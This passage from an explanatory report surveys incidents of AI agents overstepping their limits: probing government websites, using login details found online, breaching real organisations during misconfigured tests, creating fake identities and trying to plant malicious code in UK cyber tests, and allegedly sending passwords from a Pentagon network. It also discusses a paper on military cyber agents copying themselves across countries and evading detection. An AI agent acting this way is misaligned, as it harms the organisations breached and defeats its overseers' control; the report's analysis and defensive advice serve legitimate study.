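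The same investigation found aggressive probing of other sites, including those of the White House and the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense). Cable and colleagues found no case in their data of agents obtaining non-public information. Gulf News' *OpenAI's AI agents crossed the line on US government websites* mentions suspicious activity on websites associated with the Navy, but the researchers could not establish that OpenAI's agents were responsible. A department's public website is also meant to answer requests from anyone, so probing it is very different from reaching the department's command networks.

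OpenAI confirmed that an agent had used login details it found online to retrieve Census Bureau data, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's systems carried out unexpected activity on US govt websites*. The data was public, but the agent should not have used the login. The company had notified more than 100 organisations of misaligned activity by 26 September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026).

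MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity* quotes OpenAI as explaining that government sites appear so often because research tasks often direct models to authoritative public sources. An agent researching shipping or airspace might end up at a military website for the same reason that these agents ended up at the Department of Education.

### Tests that reached real organisations

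Some other breaches began with a mistake in setting up a test. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, in some cases as early as April. OpenAI disclosed a similar mistake at Irregular, an outside company that tests its models. Irregular had meant to isolate the test from the internet, but a configuration error gave the models access. Hindustan Times describes a wider series of incidents, including some with agents from Meta and Google. In several, agents tried to breach companies, universities or government bodies, and some attempts succeeded.

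A misconfigured test is weaker evidence than the Hugging Face case that agents can escape isolation, because people had accidentally left the route open. It is better evidence of what happens when people wrongly believe a system is isolated. Armed forces also make configuration mistakes, but if a network has no physical connection to the internet, a configuration mistake would not create one.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave AI agents internet access during cyber tests between 25 and 28 July. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it also disabled some safety filters to find out what the models could do. Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Took 19 Unauthorised Actions During UK Cyber Tests*, reports 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, about 8 per cent. The agents, which used Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's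 GPT-5.6 Sol, created fake identities, targeted real software developers and tried to plant malicious code. Willison (2026), in *Incident Report*, quotes the institute's finding that the attempts failed and, as far as it knew, caused no harm.

The 8 per cent figure comes from agents working on hacking challenges with some of their filters off, so it does not estimate how often an ordinary office agent would misbehave. A customer's agent would usually have a different task and more safeguards, although an attacker could remove the safeguards from a model that is free to download.

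AISI has also tested agents on a simulated network attack of 32 steps. An agent completed all the steps in 3 of 10 attempts, and in later testing the figure was 6 of 10. With only ten attempts each time, part of the improvement could be chance. The results still matter because an agent would need to carry out a long chain of actions to get from one organisation's computers to another's. But they don't show that an agent would get past people actively defending a real network, or that it could operate specialised equipment once inside.

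### An agent on the Pentagon's unclassified network

The most relevant military case became public on 29 October 2026, when WIRED reported that an employee of the contractor Accenture had connected a personal account for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to a Pentagon system. Several intelligence agencies used the system, which ran on NIPRNet, the unclassified network. The Vanguard USA's *Contractor's Claude agent ran on a DOD network, WIRED says* (2026) says that the contractor reportedly gave the agent login details so that it could write code and create cloud servers. This gave it administrative access for about two months.

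WIRED's unnamed sources say the agent appears to have sent passwords and a map of the network to an outside website. IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System* (2026) notes that a US standards agency had already flagged the site as high-risk because of a flaw that could let attackers insert instructions into a coding agent. There is no public evidence that anyone exploited the flaw in this case. Accenture disputes the allegations, saying an independent investigation found them without merit, but it did not say who investigated. The Pentagon would not comment.

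If the report is right, one person gave the agent a route and authority at the same time, as the data-sharing project did in the earlier calculation. The language model could already handle the format, so the agent would not have had to get past any barrier. Collins (2026), in *'It’s 100 percent a national security threat'*, concludes that people should stop giving agents their credentials.

WIRED found no indication that hackers had entered a classified system. However, developers often test software on NIPRNet before moving it to classified networks. Jake Williams, a former hacker for the National Security Agency, warned that code could behave normally during the test and do something harmful after the move. If reviewers missed a flaw in code that an agent wrote, the agent could therefore affect a classified network without connecting to it. Nobody has reported that this has happened.

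Commercial models already run inside classified networks, as *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) points out, so some of the outer barriers do not apply to them. Their connections determine what they can do there. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* cites a description of Claude as confined to certain parts of a classified environment, with no link to "effectors", the equipment that would carry out a weapon command. The missing link is a strong barrier because it does not depend on the model behaving well. But the description covers only one model as it was installed at the time, and a later project could connect another model differently.

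### Military cyber agents and critical infrastructure

Armed forces may also build agents designed to attack. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, argue that such agents are a credible path to catastrophe even without an AI that is more intelligent than people. They define a military cyber agent as one that plans and carries out cyber operations with no person directing it, and a catastrophe as an event of low or unknown probability that would cause enormous losses. They place the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami near the bottom of the scale for such events.

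They first argue that AI tools can already handle, or nearly handle, every stage of a cyberattack except the last, in which the attacker decides what to do with the access. They think the main remaining work is to combine the tools and make them reliable over long tasks. They acknowledge that there was no public evidence that anyone had deployed a complete agent of this kind.

They then explain that a government might want one because being able to cut off an enemy's electricity, water or fuel is a useful threat, especially for a country without nuclear weapons. Some governments might also want a system that would retaliate after an attack had killed their leaders or cut their communications. Competition could lead governments to field these systems before testing them properly.

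Dubber and Lazar compare losing control of an AI agent that can move between systems with losing control of a robotic weapon. They liken a single rogue weapon to an industrial accident because it would soon run out of fuel or ammunition. An AI agent, however, could copy itself to computers in many countries, and defenders would have to find every copy.

One objection is that current agents are too fragile to work alone against an enemy who is trying to confuse them. Dubber and Lazar reply that computer networks are easier to interpret than a battlefield, because messages follow published formats. They point to WannaCry and NotPetya, two simple malicious programs that spread around the world in 2017 and caused more than $14 billion in damage even though they could not adapt. This is a good reply, but it also suggests that much of the danger does not depend on AI agents.

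Another objection is that a large model could not copy itself without someone noticing the traffic. Dubber and Lazar answer that thieves have taken hundreds of gigabytes from companies without prompt detection. This answer is less convincing, because a copied model also needs powerful computers to run on, and their owners may notice the load. Dubber and Lazar suggest that it could use idle machines or spread its parts over many computers, but they admit that slow connections between the parts would limit its performance. They also doubt that an international ban would work, since cyber weapons are cheap to build and governments cannot reveal them for inspection without making them useless.

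The Hugging Face breach supports part of the argument. The agents kept working for days, divided up tasks and combined several previously unknown security flaws. But they ran on OpenAI's computers, and the attack faded partly because many of their runs had ended, so the breach does not support the claim about copies spreading around the world.

This makes serious damage to civilian infrastructure more plausible than it was in 2025, but there is still little evidence for a global catastrophe. The paper offers even less support for the idea that a civilian AI could command a weapon. It mostly describes harm that spreads from a military agent to civilian systems, although a military base that lost mains power as a result would also be affected. Dubber and Lazar say that physical controls and human overrides can limit the harm from weapons.

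They advise operators to divide infrastructure networks into separate segments, so that access to a water plant's controls does not also give access to the power grid, and to keep manual controls and paper records. These measures would help whichever direction the failure took. Much of this advice is old, and they say operators have often neglected it because of the cost or because they trust their existing defences.

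### Agents in traffic and fleet control

None of the incidents above involved traffic signals or a vehicle fleet, and it is unclear how many cities or fleet operators have connected agents to their controls. The number would matter less than what those agents are allowed to do. An agent that reads traffic logs and writes a report for an engineer can mislead the engineer, while one with an operator's account can change the signal timings itself.

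Connecting an AI agent to a self-driving fleet's controls would be riskier than connecting it to traffic signals. The monitor in a signal cabinet would still prevent conflicting green lights, but a dispatch account can send an order to every car the fleet has in a city. The cars would still brake for pedestrians, but a mistaken order from the agent could make hundreds of them park in the wrong places. For a military base, the most likely harm from such a mistake would be a blocked road.

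Agents could also affect traffic without controlling a live system. The agent in the Accenture case was a programming tool, and a company that would never let an agent dispatch its cars might still let one write part of their next software update. Any mistake in the agent's code would then reach the cars with a valid signature from the company. Having a person review the code and releasing the update to a few cars first would give the company two chances to find the mistake before it reached the rest.
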